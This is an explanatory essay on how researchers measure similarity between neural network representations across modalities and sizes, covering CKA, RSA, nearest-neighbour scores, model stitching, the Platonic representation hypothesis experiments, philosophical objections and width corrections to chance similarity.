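# Convergence and divergence of learned representations across modalities, model sizes and training data

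## What it means for two systems to represent the world alike

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The network passes each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, called a vector. The network's representation of an input is the vector of internal activations it assigns to that input. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to get vectors that lie close together. For example, the vectors for two photographs of dogs are usually closer to each other than to the vector for a photograph of a lorry.

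Neural networks can learn from different kinds of input, called modalities, such as images, text, audio or protein sequences. They can also differ in size and task. Researchers disagree about whether such networks nonetheless come to represent the world in the same way, and whether people represent it that way too. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about method, because it is not obvious how to compare two systems that have no parts in common, or what a high similarity score would establish.

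### Why researchers compare similarities

Comparing two networks' vectors number by number, the first with the first and so on, fails even when the networks have the same design and training data. Training starts from random values, so a unit that responds to fur may be number 17 in one network and number 402 in the other. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the available measures, note that researchers usually treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary. There may also be no single unit for fur, since a network can spread the same information over many units. And the two vectors often differ in length, so some numbers have no counterpart.

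Two networks can represent the same inputs with different vectors and still preserve the relations between those inputs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of running one algorithm twice on the same data. The vector for "cat" points in a different direction each time but keeps its place relative to the other vectors. Researchers therefore replace each network's vectors with a kernel, a table with one row and one column for every input, in which each cell holds the similarity of two inputs. The usual measure of similarity is the inner product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Rotating the whole space changes the vectors but not their inner products. The tables for two networks are also the same size, even if their vectors have different numbers of entries, because a table's size depends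 only on the number of inputs.

The same method works across modalities if the inputs are matched, so that if row 12 of one table belongs to a picture, row 12 of the other belongs to its caption. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which conjectures that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, defines representational alignment as the similarity of two such tables. Two systems are aligned to the degree that they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

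Comparing two models' outputs is simpler than comparing their internal representations, but it doesn't establish whether those representations are alike. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models may give the same answers while differing internally.

A measure of similarity between representations should surely ignore rotations, but it should not ignore every invertible linear change. These changes include ones that stretch some directions and squash others, and the argument for ignoring them is that the next layer of the network could undo them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that a measure that ignores all such changes gives every representation the same score once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. With 1,000 photographs and 2,000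 neurons, for example, the measure could not tell one network from another.

### Four measures and what they leave out

Model stitching, the most hands-on of the common methods, joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another through a small trained adapter. The adapter is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). If the hybrid still does its task well, the two networks had compatible representations where they were joined, apart from any differences the adapter corrected. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi aligned a network trained on object photographs with one trained on photographs of places, and the result still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the late ones. Stitching gives no evidence about information that the late layers never use. It also allows for more than a rotation between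 the two representations, because an affine map can stretch them too.

Neuroscientists faced the coordinate problem before machine learning researchers did, since a brain scan and a recording from single neurons have no units in common either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to address it. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, RSA computes a table of similarities (or distances) between inputs for each system, lists the entries below the diagonal, and correlates the two lists. For 1,000 inputs, each list has 499,500 entries. The original version used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the entries and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Every pair of inputs counts equally, and most pairs in a varied collection are largely unrelated, so RSA mostly measures how two systems arrange unlike things.

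Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, also uses every pair but weighs them by size. One first centres each kernel, which removes the effect of the average vector, then treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖), for centred K and L.

The result runs from 0 to 1, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and neither a rotation nor a uniform rescaling alters it. Kornblith and colleagues introduced the measure for comparing networks and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and asked, for each layer, which layer of another copy resembled it most. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, against 45.4 per cent for linear regression and at most 15.1 per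 cent for the measures based on canonical correlation, an older statistical technique. (On Transformers, the design behind current language models, all the measures did tolerably well.)

CKA's weakness comes from the same calculation. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA weights each direction in the activations by the variance it explains, so agreement along a few dominant directions can produce a high score even when everything else differs. In the 64-unit second-to-last layer of two of their networks, the shared part had about ten dimensions, and the images they used had ten classes. This looks like agreement on coarse structure, the broad categories, and seems to tell us little about fine structure, the ordering of items within a category.

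The mutual nearest-neighbour score goes to the other extreme and looks only at each item's closest companions. For every item i, list its k nearest neighbours in system A and its k nearest neighbours in system B, leaving out the item itself. Count how many items appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all n items. In the notation of *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026):

score = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

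Here "mutual" refers to the two systems, and two items need not be each other's neighbours. The gallery is the set of items searched for neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score uses only the identities of the neighbours and does not require any distances to agree. The score also ignores the order of the neighbours and everything beyond the k-th.

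Huh and colleagues adopted this score after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of one modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter. That seems reasonable, but a trend in their score only concerns local neighbourhoods. Testing whether two systems share an overall map of the world requires another measure.

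### Six captioned pictures

To illustrate the calculation, suppose that an image model and a language model each reduce an input to a single number, so the distance between two inputs is the difference between their numbers. The image model places pictures partly by their scenery, while the language model places captions by the kind of thing they mention. The example uses k = 2.

| Picture and caption | Image model | Language model | Two nearest, image | Two nearest, language | Shared |
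|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 0 | 0 | sofa dog, snow dog | sofa dog, snow dog | 2 |
| Dog on a sofa | 1 | 3 | cat, snow dog | snow dog, cat | 2 |
| Dog in snow | 5 | 4 | wolf, lorry | sofa dog, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf in snow | 6 | 7 | snow dog, lorry | snow dog, sofa dog | 1 |
| Lorry in snow | 8 | 12 | wolf, snow dog | ferry, wolf | 1 |
| Ferry at a quay | 13 | 13 | lorry, wolf | lorry, wolf | 2 |

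The two models share 9 neighbours out of a possible 12, and the score is 0.75.

A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because neighbours picked at random would score 0.4 on average. Each of the language model's k random picks would be on the image model's list with probability k/(n − 1), since that list contains k of the n − 1 other items, and here k/(n − 1) is 2/5. The ferry gets a full score because both models list the wolf as its second neighbour, and they do so only because the gallery has nothing else that resembles a ferry. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives the chance level as k/n, which is nearly the same in a large gallery. For ten neighbours, it is about 0.0098 among 1,024 items and 0.00001 among a million. CKA has no chance level this simple, so researchers estimate one by shuffling the pairs and scoring again, which is called a permutation baseline.

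The same six pictures show how much the measures can disagree. With the numbers in the table, RSA (as a rank correlation of the fifteen distances) is 0.79 and CKA is 0.88. Moving the ferry in the image model from 13 to 130 changes no list of neighbours, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score stays at 0.75. But RSA drops to 0.63, and CKA falls to 0.43 because the ferry now supplies most of the variance. Whether the two models have become less alike depends on whether similarity includes how far the ferry is from the other pictures or only which pictures are nearest to it.

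### Four claims that travel together

Scores like these turn up in arguments about much larger matters, where writers often run four claims together:

- Two systems are similar now.
- Similarity grows as systems become more capable.
- The endpoint they share reflects reality.
- The endpoint they share matches human concepts.

A high alignment score, compared with a suitable baseline, is evidence only that two systems are similar now. Convergence means that alignment rises as models become larger, better or more broadly trained, and showing it requires a series of models and a measure that treats small and large ones fairly. Even if alignment does rise, the models may be converging on a bias in their training data. Networks all trained on holiday photographs, for example, might come to share a representation that reflects what holidaymakers choose to photograph. Arguing that models converge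 on reality would require a separate test of accuracy, such as predicting things outside the training data. Only a comparison with people can show a match with human concepts, because an accurate model might divide the world into categories that no person has thought of.

Ramidi and Scharp draw similar distinctions, with five theses instead of four, and work out which depends on which. All five presuppose some shared structure, which could be accurate without growing, or grow without being accurate. Ramidi and Scharp accept that this structure exists, take no position on its growth or accuracy, and reject the further idea, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. One of their arguments is that representations can align well even for things that don't exist. "Dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart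 sits near the Portuguese words for the same things, and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern.

How much this counts against Huh and colleagues' hypothesis depends on how one reads it. If it is a claim about what ultimately exists, the dragon is a good counterexample. However, their stated hypothesis is about a statistical model of the events that generate the data, and those events include people telling and painting dragon stories. On that reading, a network that puts dragons near serpents has learned something true about people.

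### Concepts that only one side has

When one of the two systems is a person, a single similarity score hides the difference between concepts only the machine has and concepts only the person has, which matters in practice. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a picture by co-author Been Kim of two overlapping regions, where H is what people represent and M is what a machine represents. The overlap holds shared concepts, the rest of M holds concepts that the machine uses and people lack, and the rest of H holds human-only concepts. Schut and colleagues complain that most research on the inner workings of networks has looked only at the overlap or tried to force all of M into it.

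They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps to solve some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds. The definition suggests testing a concept by passing it to another learner and checking whether that learner does better at the task. Researchers often model a concept in a network as a direction in activation space, called a concept vector.

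Low alignment between a person and a machine could mean that the machine lacks something people know, which would need repair, or that it has found something people could learn. A high score doesn't rule out either possibility. A concept that matters in a few rare cases may account for very little of the variance in the activations, so its absence from one system would barely lower the CKA score.

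### What hangs on the answer

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), calls the optimistic view of convergence the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many kinds of learner arrive at the same abstractions because the world can be summarised better in some ways than in others. If he is right, someone who examines the inside of an unfamiliar system can expect to find representations of trees and people in a form that a human could recognise and refer to.

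The opposing view is that abstractions depend on the observer's senses, interests and data. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate this with an experiment from John Locke. If one hand has been warmed and the other cooled, the same room-temperature water feels cold to the first and hot to the second. On this account, whether the water is hot depends partly on the hand that feels it. Huh and colleagues accept this view in part, agreeing that two models cannot reach the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. For example, a caption does not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They suggest that the information the inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how far alignment can rise, but they leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

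Agreement between image models and language models cannot by itself decide between the two views, because a believer in natural abstractions and a sceptic could both have predicted it. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and Ramidi and Scharp trace the shared structure to patterns in how human beings experience the world. Better evidence would come from systems trained on data that depends less on human description, such as protein sequences, measurements of galaxies, or games that a program has played only against itself.

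## Images and text: the experiment behind the Platonic representation hypothesis

In early 2023 Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory at MIT, began meeting regularly with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss what happens inside neural networks as they grow. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), they reasoned that growing agreement between networks trained on the same photographs might reflect only the quirks of those photographs. Agreement is harder to explain that way when the networks were trained on different photographs, and harder still when one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text.

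A year later they published the Platonic representation hypothesis, supporting it with older results, two new experiments and a mathematical argument about what representations should converge to.

### Networks with interchangeable parts

Much of the older evidence comes from stitching two networks together through a small adapter. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) started with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Its first answer is wrong for 43 per cent of the test photographs. They replaced its early layers with those of a network trained to recognise places. Without an adapter, the hybrid was wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. With one, the error was 43 per cent when they replaced only the first layer, 47 per cent for the first two and 65 per cent for the first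 five. When the five replacement layers came from another network trained on ImageNet, the error was 50 per cent. What the early layers learn seems to depend little on what the photographs show, while the later layers are partly specific to their task.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal representations, incompatible with those of other networks. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The researchers measured the stitching penalty, the extra error of the hybrid compared with the network that supplied its late layers. The penalty was at most about 3 per cent for networks that differed only in their random starting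 values. When a network trained on labelled images was joined to a self-supervised one, which had learned from a task constructed out of the images themselves, the penalty was still no more than about 5 per cent, although CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

The adapter itself could be doing the learning, so Bansal and colleagues also tried stitching in an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at late layers. They also found that early layers from a network that was wider, or trained longer or on more data, improved a weaker network when they replaced its own early layers. No similarity score could have detected this asymmetry. The result is closer to convergence than compatibility alone is, because it suggests that the better network has a better version of the same representation.

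However, stitching may be too lenient a test of similarity. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that a layer from one network could replace another network's layers up to the matching depth or any earlier one. A working hybrid may therefore mean only that the inserted layer still contains enough information for the rest of the network to use. It doesn't establish that the two networks go through the same stages.

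Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Moschella and colleagues, who used the similarities between inputs to connect networks without a trained adapter. This let an encoder trained on English work with a decoder trained on French. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found individual units that respond to the same pattern in a range of image models, which they called Rosetta neurons. Merullo and colleagues connected an image model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

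### Seventy-eight image models

Huh and colleagues wanted to know whether networks become more compatible as they improve. For their first experiment they collected 78 image models and tested each on 19 classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which covers natural photographs as well as specialised and artificial images. For each task they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representations. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78.

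Huh and colleagues then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved, and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score between the models in each group. The score used ten neighbours in a gallery of 1,000 photographs of places. Representations were more similar among models that solved many tasks than among models that solved few.

The choice of models complicates this. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets, an older design, trained on dozens of different datasets, including many collections of synthetic images. One more was a ResNet with random weights. The other 17 were vision transformers, a newer design, trained mostly on large collections of photographs. The transformers probably make up most of the top groups, and ResNets trained on synthetic images most of the bottom ones. If so, the strong models may be alike partly because they share a design and were trained on similar photographs,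 and the weak ones may differ because each was trained on different data. Separating the effect of competence from these other causes would require strong models with different designs and different training data.

### Pictures against captions

The second experiment comes closer to that, because the image models took no text as input and the language models took no pictures. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to image models trained in five ways and the captions to language models from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA (eleven language models, according to Quanta Magazine). They scored each pair of models as before, by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10.

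"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" ranked the language models by how well they predict ordinary web text, measured in bits per byte. Better predictions mean fewer bits are needed to encode each byte of text. Alignment with the image models rose roughly linearly with this ability, and it also rose with the quality of the image model. Nothing in training encouraged the two kinds of model to agree, except in the case of CLIP, an image model that learns by matching pictures to captions. CLIP had the highest scores, as one would expect, and its alignment with language models dropped after further training on image classification alone.

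The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours. Random lists would share about 0.1, so the score was some sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight neighbours in ten still differed. Huh and colleagues ask whether the remaining gap between this score and a perfect 1 is noise or a sign of major differences, and leave the question open.

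Several of their choices affect the score. For captions, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), because the last token alone gave no strong signal. Transformers have many layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two models should match, so they compared every pair and kept the highest score. Picking the highest of many scores raises the result even for unrelated models, and larger models allow more comparisons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, the upward trend then remained in neighbour scores but largely disappeared in measures such as CKA.

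Huh and colleagues had already seen signs of that difference. They built a version of CKA that uses only the k nearest neighbours and is the same as ordinary CKA when k covers the whole gallery. The trend was clear for small k and grew less conclusive as k increased. Better language models apparently resemble image models in which items they represent as most alike, but the resemblance is much less clear in how they arrange everything else.

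If the shared representation were becoming more accurate, it should also become more useful. Huh and colleagues therefore tested whether language models that align more closely with DINOv2, a self-supervised image model, also do better on two text-only tests. Scores on common-sense reasoning rose steadily with alignment, while scores on school mathematics stayed low and then rose sharply. The hypothesis predicts this, but the evidence is weak because larger models do better at most things, and alignment could rise alongside mathematical skill without contributing to it. Ramidi and Scharp cite work by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in which the link between alignment and performance weakened or even turned negative on tasks where each modality carries information that the other lacks. Recognizing sarcasm is one such task, because the tone of voice can reverse the meaning of the words.

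Schnaus and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp also describe, ran a more practical test. They tried to match image classes to words without any known pairs, using only the similarities within each modality. Their method correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10 per cent. The agreement between the two modalities is thus strong enough to use, at least for a few broad categories.

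#### Longer captions

Part of the gap between 0.16 and 1 may come from the captions, since a short caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures that people had described at great length. They instructed a language model to condense each description to various lengths while keeping as much visual information as possible, and found that alignment increased with caption length.

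So the score depends on the test material as well as on the models. This cuts both ways. Fuller descriptions might reveal more agreement than Wikipedia's captions do, but the captions might also be unusually favourable. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has advised three of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that pictures and text in the Wikipedia dataset contain very similar information by design. Most of what people encounter is harder to translate, and he points out that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Isola's answer is that science looks for universals, so cases of convergence interest him more than cases where it may be absent. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study. It's a poor way to find out how general convergence is, because for that the failures have to count too. (A later test with a far larger gallery and newer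 models has made the choice of test material a central issue.)

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Training a network amounts to choosing one function f from the set F of functions that its design can express. The chosen function should have a low average error L on the training data, sometimes with an added penalty R for complexity:

f* = the f in F that minimises E[L(f, x)] + R(f)

Huh and colleagues derive a pressure towards convergence from each part of this formula.

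The first concerns the error term. Every additional task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer of them can serve a hundred tasks than can serve ten. Cao and Yamins call the idea that harder goals have fewer solutions the contravariance principle. Predicting the next word counts as many tasks, since continuing a recipe takes different knowledge from continuing a legal judgment. However, the few remaining solutions need not be similar. The equation x² = 9 has only two solutions, and they lie on opposite sides of zero. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that the representations that can serve many tasks resemble one another.

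The second pressure, capacity, concerns F. The argument assumes, as Huh and colleagues state openly, that some representation is the best one for a wide range of training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks of different design may learn different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, and so more likely to learn the same representation.

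Greater capacity could also make networks' representations diverge, because a network with billions of parameters can fit the same data in far more ways than a small one. The third pressure, a bias toward simplicity, would counter this. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty R, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that this bias gets stronger with size.

Ramidi and Scharp bring up a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. The word looks contrived to an English speaker, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally contrived definition of "green". Ramidi and Scharp use the puzzle to argue that the categories people find natural may not be fundamental. It also bears on simplicity bias, because what counts as simple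 may depend on the concepts one starts with. The same things may be simple for different networks because people build them from the same components. If so, the networks could converge without getting any closer to how the world is organised.

The three pressures would explain why agreement grows, but not why pictures and text contain anything to agree on, as Ramidi and Scharp also note. Huh and colleagues address the second question with a mathematical argument.

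### What a contrastive learner converges to

In this idealized model, the world is a sequence of separate events, and each event produces an observation in every modality, such as a picture x and a sentence y. A contrastive learner receives two observations at a time and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments (a positive pair) or from moments picked at random (a negative pair). It assigns each observation a vector and judges the pair only by the inner product of the two vectors, so it must learn vectors whose inner product is large for observations that tend to occur together.

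The best it can do is make the inner product equal to the logarithm of the odds that a pair is positive. By Bayes' rule, these odds depend on how often a and b occur near each other compared with how often they would meet by chance:

log [P(positive | a, b) / P(negative | a, b)] = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c

The constant c depends only on the proportion of positive pairs in training. The term before it is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

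Suppose fire engines make up 5 per cent of events and smoke 10 per cent. By chance, a fire engine and smoke would form 0.5 per cent of nearby pairs. If they actually form 2 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A learner trained on equal numbers of positive and negative pairs should put the odds at four to one that a picture of a fire engine and a picture of smoke come from nearby moments.

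With enough data and a good enough training procedure, the learner's table of inner products, its kernel, therefore becomes a table of PMI values plus a constant. This much concerns a single modality. The step to a second one needs the assumption that observations are one-to-one: every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. Each picture is then exactly as frequent as its event, and two pictures occur together exactly as often as their events do. The same holds for sentences. So both modalities have the PMI table of the events themselves:

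⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y

Here z_a and z_b are the events, f_X is the image learner, and f_Y is the text learner. The two learners end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant, even though they have no inputs in common.

Real captions violate the assumption. Suppose that delivery lorries also make up 5 per cent of events but occur near smoke only as often as chance predicts, so their PMI with smoke is 0. Suppose also that the captions call both kinds of vehicle "a lorry". In text, lorries then make up 10 per cent of events. Chance predicts that they form 1 per cent of pairs with smoke, but they form 2.5 per cent, so the PMI is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The image learner converges on 0 for delivery lorries and 1.39 for the other vehicle, while the text learner converges on 0.92 for both. More data and larger networks would not help, because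 each learner already matches the statistics of its own data. This also suggests why longer captions raised the alignment, because a description that mentions the ladder and the siren distinguishes the two vehicles.

Another, less discussed condition is that the PMI table must be a table of inner products, which not every table of numbers can be. Huh and colleagues prove that it is one, once a suitable constant is added, if the world is smooth enough, meaning that different events never occur together more often than chance, have PMI values that lie close together, and recur often enough near themselves. The fire engine and the smoke violate this condition because they occur together more often than chance. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed, since networks could converge without representing the table exactly.

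The mathematics also does not match the experiment. The derivation assumes contrastive learning, whereas the language models in the experiment learn by predicting the next token, although Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners pick up co-occurrence as well. More importantly, if the derivation described real models, their kernels would match for every pair of inputs, and CKA would approach 1 because it ignores a constant added to the whole table. The experiment found only partial agreement, clearest among close neighbours. The derivation shows how learners in two modalities could reach the same representation, but not how closely actual models meet the conditions it requires.

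### Colours from pixels and from words

Colour gives a small test of whether co-occurrence in images and in text leads to the same structure. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues repeated this comparison for words and added one for images.

For images, the researchers worked out which colours are close from pixel counts, without a neural network. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10, with the two pixels in each pair at most four pixels apart. They rounded the colours to a grid and treated each grid cell as a separate symbol, so the data didn't record that two shades of red are similar. Then they counted how often each pair of colours occurred together and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI), treating colours with a high PMI as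 close.

For words, they took 20 common colour words from a study in which 51 people named the 330 colours on a standard chart. They put each word into three short sentences, such as "This color is [word]", and took the vectors from two language models, one trained by contrastive learning and the other by predicting missing words. The distances between each model's vectors formed a second and a third table.

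The last step was to turn each table into a map using multidimensional scaling, a standard method that places the colours in three-dimensional space so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. This leaves the orientation of the map undetermined, so Huh and colleagues rotated, shifted, rescaled and if necessary flipped each map to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different to people. The pixels and both language models gave roughly the same layout as CIELAB.

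The result from pixels is striking because the counts contained no information about which colours look alike. The method works because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, which varies gradually in shade. The text result is just as interesting, since the models had never seen a colour. But colour is a favourable case, because it has only three dimensions, the experiment used only 20 words, and the comparison relies on looking at fitted maps. It is also odd evidence for a reality independent of observers, since CIELAB describes human perception. As Ramidi and Scharp point out, ordinary photographs record only the band of light that human eyes detect, and image compression discards details that people tend not to notice. A bee that could take photographs and name colours might produce two maps that agree with each other but not with the human ones.

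### Where the hypothesis may fail

Huh and colleagues first discuss a limit that comes from the one-to-one assumption. Modalities that contain different information can align only up to a point. This limit may not matter much in practice, since CLIP learns only what pictures and captions have in common and still does well on many purely visual tasks.

They also expect convergence only among systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. For a narrow task, a shortcut unrelated to the wider world may even work better than an accurate model, and such shortcuts could become more attractive if computing power or energy is scarce. They had not seen the same level of convergence in robotics as in vision and language, which they attribute partly to slow and expensive hardware that limits the training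 data.

Their third concern is that AI researchers often want their systems to reason and perform as humans do, and favour designs that run well on the hardware they have. If everyone copies the same successful designs, the resulting models will resemble one another, and perhaps people, even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible. This is hard to rule out with existing models. The language models in the experiment came from different developers, but all of them are transformers trained to predict text, and the image models were also transformers.

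### From agreement to reality

Isola told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". The philosophical replies accept much of the evidence for alignment but question what it shows about that world. A rising alignment score is compatible with two of the possible answers, which *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) calls structural realism and structural idealism. Structural realists hold that structures exist in nature and that science discovers them, while structural idealists hold that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it.

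*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the observed convergence and the use of kernels, but argues that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from either. A kernel records only how inputs relate to one another, and the derivation ends in a statistic about which observations occur together, which doesn't require an ideal object behind them. The paper's alternative draws on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category such as games have overlapping similarities but no single essence, and the category is still useful. On this view, pictures and words fit together because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. Models converge on this system of use, and their shared geometry reflects people's habits at one point in time, which keep changing.

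Both readings can explain why "telephone" was once associated with "hallway" and is now associated with "camera". People use the word differently, and under Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, the change can also reflect changed events in the world. The readings disagree about whether there is a fixed endpoint. If people's habits of description changed while the things they described stayed the same, a representation of use should change, but a representation of the things should not. Comparing models trained on descriptions of the same objects from different periods or cultures would be one way to test this.

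A different objection concerns what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state arises whenever a person sees a dog, and sometimes also when the person sees a horse in bad light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the person is wrong about the horse, or it could mean "dog, or horse in bad light", in which case the person is right both times. Knowing what the state correlates with doesn't settle which meaning is correct, or whether the state is about the dog, the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina.

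Landau and Keren argue that alignment scores have the same problem. If two networks both place badly lit horses among the dogs, they agree perfectly, and the score doesn't reveal the error. Similar structure is evidence that two systems organise their inputs in the same way, but it doesn't establish what either system represents.

The derivation makes this objection stronger than Landau and Keren say. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture, events and pictures have identical statistics. Nothing in the mathematics then distinguishes a network that models dogs from one that models patterns of pixels. Huh and colleagues come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning, and suggest that the joint distribution of these indices could itself be the Platonic reality. This version is easier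 to defend but claims less, because "reality" now means whatever statistics the modalities have in common.

Landau and Keren look to teleosemantics to determine what a representation represents. On this family of theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. In Ruth Millikan's classic version, the function comes from evolution, which would exclude neural networks. Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to arise from learning and feedback, so a trained network could have representations in this sense. Researchers would then have to find out which later parts of a network use a given representation, what they use it for, and what goes wrong when it misfires. Stitching comes closer to answering these questions than neighbour scores do, because it tests whether one network can use what another has computed.

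Landau and Keren also take Gröger, Wen and Brbić's correction of the scores as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. This seems to confuse two different problems. Chance agreement can raise the score of networks that have nothing in common, and a better baseline corrects for that. The disjunction problem would remain even if two networks had a perfect score.

Huh and colleagues allow for a modest reading, in which models come to share a statistical model and nothing more. These objections don't refute that reading, but they count against the stronger one, which Huh and colleagues invite by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

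Ramidi and Scharp trace the agreement to human experience. They quote Anders Søgaard's example of someone describing a hiking trip, who is likely to use words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because these things occur together in people's experience. Photographs of the trip would show them together for the same reason. The world causes the pattern in both modalities through people, who choose what to photograph and what to write about. Ramidi and Scharp also object that Huh and colleagues' derivation treats every text and picture as an observation of an event, when many texts and images are not.

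Ramidi and Scharp propose using a simulated environment to test how much of the agreement between models comes from the world and how much comes from the people who describe it. Researchers would control the environment's underlying factors, generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from it, and train a separate model on each type of data. They would then check whether the models recover the known factors or only agree with one another. They could also add noise to one modality, or remove part of its data, and observe when the models stop agreeing.

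## Correcting similarity scores for model size

In the picture-and-caption experiment, better language models aligned more closely with image models. But better models also tend to have longer vectors and more layers, and either can raise a similarity score even when two models have learned nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues worked out how large both effects are, designed a correction and repeated the experiment with it. Maria Brbić, who heads the laboratory, says in EPFL's article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the work started when she wondered why a measure should give a similarity above zero to two random models that have never seen any data and so share no learned structure.

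### Why wide networks look alike

Suppose two networks produce unrelated random vectors. One way to calculate linear CKA, the version of CKA based on inner products, starts with the covariance between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but the measured ones are not, because over a limited number of inputs any two random units vary together slightly by chance. CKA squares the covariances, so these chance covariances add up instead of cancelling out.

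If every unit has a variance of 1 and there are n inputs, each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Two networks of widths d_x and d_y have d_x · d_y pairs of units, so the expected total is

E‖C‖² = d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

where C is the table of measured covariances. For 1,024 pictures and two networks of width 768, the total comes to about 577, although the true value is zero. CKA then divides by a quantity that also grows with width, but not fast enough to compensate. For independent data with equal variance in every direction, and networks of the same width d, the result is roughly

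CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

The chance score is about 0.43 at a width of 768, 0.80 at 4,096 and 0.89 at 8,192. In the picture-and-caption experiment, widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of pictures to eight times that number. Real networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance score but doesn't eliminate it. Using more inputs also lowers it greatly, and with 100,000 pictures it would be below 0.01 at a width of 768.

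Every item is highly similar to itself in any network. In a very wide random network, the inner products between different items are small by comparison, so the kernel, the table of inner products between all pairs of items, is close to one on the diagonal and zero everywhere else. Any two such networks therefore have similar kernels, whatever they represent.

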